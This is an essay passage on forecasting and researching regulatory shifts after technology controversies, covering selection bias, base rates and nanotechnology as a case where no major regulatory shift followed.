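Most of these forecasts were too vague to score. A useful forecast would name the kind of incident, the kind of law and a date. For example, a forecaster might give a 30 per cent chance that Congress will pass a law by the end of 2027 letting an agency block the release of a model. One such forecast is little evidence of the forecaster's accuracy, but if somebody made a hundred forecasts at 30 per cent, about different technologies and countries, about 30 should come true if the probabilities are accurate.

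### The cases nobody studies

Such a record would also correct a bias in the historical evidence. Nuclear power, CFCs and GM crops are famous partly because the rules governing them changed. Someone who studies only cases like these will find warning signs before almost every shift, but cannot tell how often the same signs appear without a shift following.

In a hypothetical set of 100 technologies that caused public controversy, 10 went through a systemic shift. News coverage surged beforehand for 9 of those 10, but it also surged for 45 of the other 90. A historian of the 10 shifts would report that coverage surged before 90 per cent of them. An official who sees a surge today needs to know what share of surges were followed by a shift, which is 9 out of 54, or about 17 per cent.

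Selecting cases by their outcome also distorts tests of early-warning signals. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings (2012) simulated systems that sometimes collapsed purely by chance. When they selected only the runs that ended in collapse, the usual statistics gave false warnings more often than they should have, because a random drift towards collapse looks like a gradual loss of stability in runs chosen this way.

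Some research on policy change avoids this problem. Studies of American budgets include every spending category in every year, whether or not its funding changed.

For technology, researchers could choose cases by an event that happens before the outcome is known, such as a public call for a moratorium. Their cases would then include recombinant DNA and AI, but also nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the molecular scale. In the early 2000s, campaigners called for a moratorium on nanotechnology, newspapers wrote about self-copying machines that might consume the planet, and Prince Charles raised concerns, as he had about GM food. Governments commissioned reports and later added some labelling and reporting rules, but there was no shift comparable to Europe's rules on GM crops.
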